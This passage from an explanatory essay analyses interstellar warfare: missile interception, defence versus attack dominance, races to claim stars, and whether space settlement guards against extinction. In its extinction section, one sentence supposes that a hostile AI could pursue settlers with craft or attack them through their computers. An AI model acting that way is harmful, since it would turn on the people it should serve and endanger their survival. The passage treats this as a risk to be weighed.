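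Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but the defender can see them coming. A missile launched from 2.5 million light years away at 90% of the speed of light would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could make it miss by about 10,000 kilometres, without destroying it, by changing its sideways speed by 0.3 metres a second while it was still a light year away. Launching a million-tonne missile would take roughly 500 million times as much energy as that push, even if the defender pushed it using only the pressure of light. The missile could steer back, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors or wreck its engines. The defender would need sentries far out in space, because a defender who first saw the missile when it was one light hour away would have less than seven minutes before it arrived.

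An invasion fleet would do worst, because it must slow down before it lands, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years. It would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. Wiblin concluded that a prepared galaxy is extremely hard to conquer and that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, would make more paperclips by staying at home. The exceptions are attackers who want the damage itself. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg gave the example of a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and thinks its neighbours are causing it.

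### Why the distance matters

The calculation assumes a conflict between two galaxies, and defence has less of an advantage over shorter distances. In an attack on the nearest star, the attacker's information and its beam would together take about eight years to travel, and a habitat that dodged at 1 kilometre a second could move about 265 million kilometres in that time. A beam with the power of one Sun could burn through a metre of rock everywhere within that distance in about 200 days. Dodging ten times as fast would make the attack take a hundred times as much energy, so the defender still has good options but cannot ignore the threat.

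Sandberg also thought that the likelihood of war would depend on distance. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris can reach their targets quickly. A settlement on Mars would have months to avoid a missile. Once travel between stars became easy, a single solar system might be too small for several hostile powers to share, but war across the largest distances seems very unlikely. The fears of Deudney and Torres therefore apply best to the places that people would settle first, and much less to civilisations millions of light years apart.

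Settlers might be safe even if defence didn't take far fewer resources than attack. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to interstellar conflict, points out that no attack could be certain to succeed completely. Habitats in the outer parts of a solar system might survive, or colony ships might already have left, and the survivors could retaliate. That risk would deter a cautious rival, but not one that didn't mind losing most of its members.

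The best-defended civilisation would take its stars apart for fuel and scatter its people among billions of moving habitats, which would waste some energy and make communication slower than around a star. Wiblin thought these losses were tolerable. But settlers who accepted them would grow a little more slowly than settlers who didn't, so competition could favour less cautious settlers until the first attack came.

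### First claims

If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space could last as long as anyone wants to keep it. MacAskill argued that this may be the case, and that the starting distribution would then shape everything afterwards, even if owners later traded. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep that power. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would get them. If a committee divided them according to a principle, it might choose a bad one.

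The division could also come early. MacAskill estimated that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. This is plausible, since an hour of the Sun's output, shared among 100 billion craft, could accelerate about 25 kilograms per craft to 99% of the speed of light. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival.

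The race to settle space might be decided before any ship leaves the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, describes a contest for control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. A power could build a swarm of solar panels around the Sun and use their energy to mine material for more panels. In one published 31-year plan, 99% of the mining happens in the last four years. By the post's estimate, if someone invested $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The author admits that the timescales are a subjective judgement. A reader objected that economies on Earth still have so much room to grow that one power might pull ahead without going to space.

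Early advantages may already be forming. A November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The guests also considered whether America could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how they might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites.

A reader's comment under Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects at perhaps 80%. On that estimate, leaving locusts uncontrolled would lose about 20% of the expected value of the future, since they would take nearly everything in the other 20% of cases and little in the rest. This is one person's judgement, and it leaves out the race for unclaimed stars, which locusts could win even if defence protects the stars that people have already claimed. The same reader thought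 that a race to launch probes might do comparable damage, because it would put anyone who stopped to reflect at a disadvantage.

If defence is dominant, people in the first decades of settlement would have far more influence than people at any later time. War would die out because attackers would lose more than they gained, and competition could no longer change values inside a claimed system. If attack is dominant, settlement would not end the conflict. Each power would have to keep up with its most aggressive neighbour until one of them had conquered the rest.

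### Whether settlement protects against extinction

Sagan and many later writers hoped that settling space would make civilisation safe, but Thorstad thought people would spread too slowly for that. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an EA Forum critique of Thorstad, agrees that dealing with one risk at a time is not enough, because new ones keep appearing. It says humanity will not last without "a real game-changer". Independent settlements could be such a change, since they protect against many dangers at once, including some nobody has thought of.

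Thorstad's point about speed is strong if progress continues at today's pace, but much weaker if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade and makes settlement possible within a few years. In that case, though, AI would also be the greatest danger, and a hostile AI could send craft after the settlers or attack them through their computers.

Having many settlements protects only against disasters that stay local, and it increases the number of people who could cause one that spreads. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, another EA Forum post, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay as possible causes of such a disaster. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, and vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light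 and destroy everything in its path. According to the post, if there were hundreds of thousands of independent powers, one of them would almost inevitably cause such a disaster eventually.

Suppose that each settlement has a 20% chance per century of a local disaster that destroys it, independently of the others, and a one-in-a-million chance of starting a disaster that destroys them all:

| Settlements | Chance per century that local disasters destroy all of them | Chance per century that one starts a disaster for all |
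|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | about 10% |

On these assumptions, ten settlements cut the post-transition hazard to about 0.001%, low enough to make surviving the transition enormously valuable in Thorstad's model. With 100,000 settlements, the hazard is back to half its starting level. Which part of the table applies depends on whether galaxy-wide disasters are possible. A reader of the post thought such disasters would require physicists to be badly wrong about how the world works, and that otherwise a civilisation with even one swarm of solar panels around a star would be almost invulnerable. If so, the last column is close to zero and the hazard keeps falling as settlements multiply.

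Another reader suggested that craft flying away from each other at nearly the speed of light could escape any disaster behind them, but a disaster that spread at the speed of light would eventually catch them. One that began on Earth 1,000 years after a craft had left at 99% of light speed would reach it about 99,000 years later. The expansion of the universe would protect them better. Distant galaxies are moving apart ever faster, so settlers who got far enough away would be beyond the reach of any signal, weapon or collapse that began here. Sandberg made the same point about vacuum decay, which could not destroy everything because of this expansion.

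A wave of settlers that left soon after the transition could make complete extinction almost impossible, even if the settlers never made peace with one another. But they would carry the values of whoever launched them, and nobody left behind could catch up to change those values.
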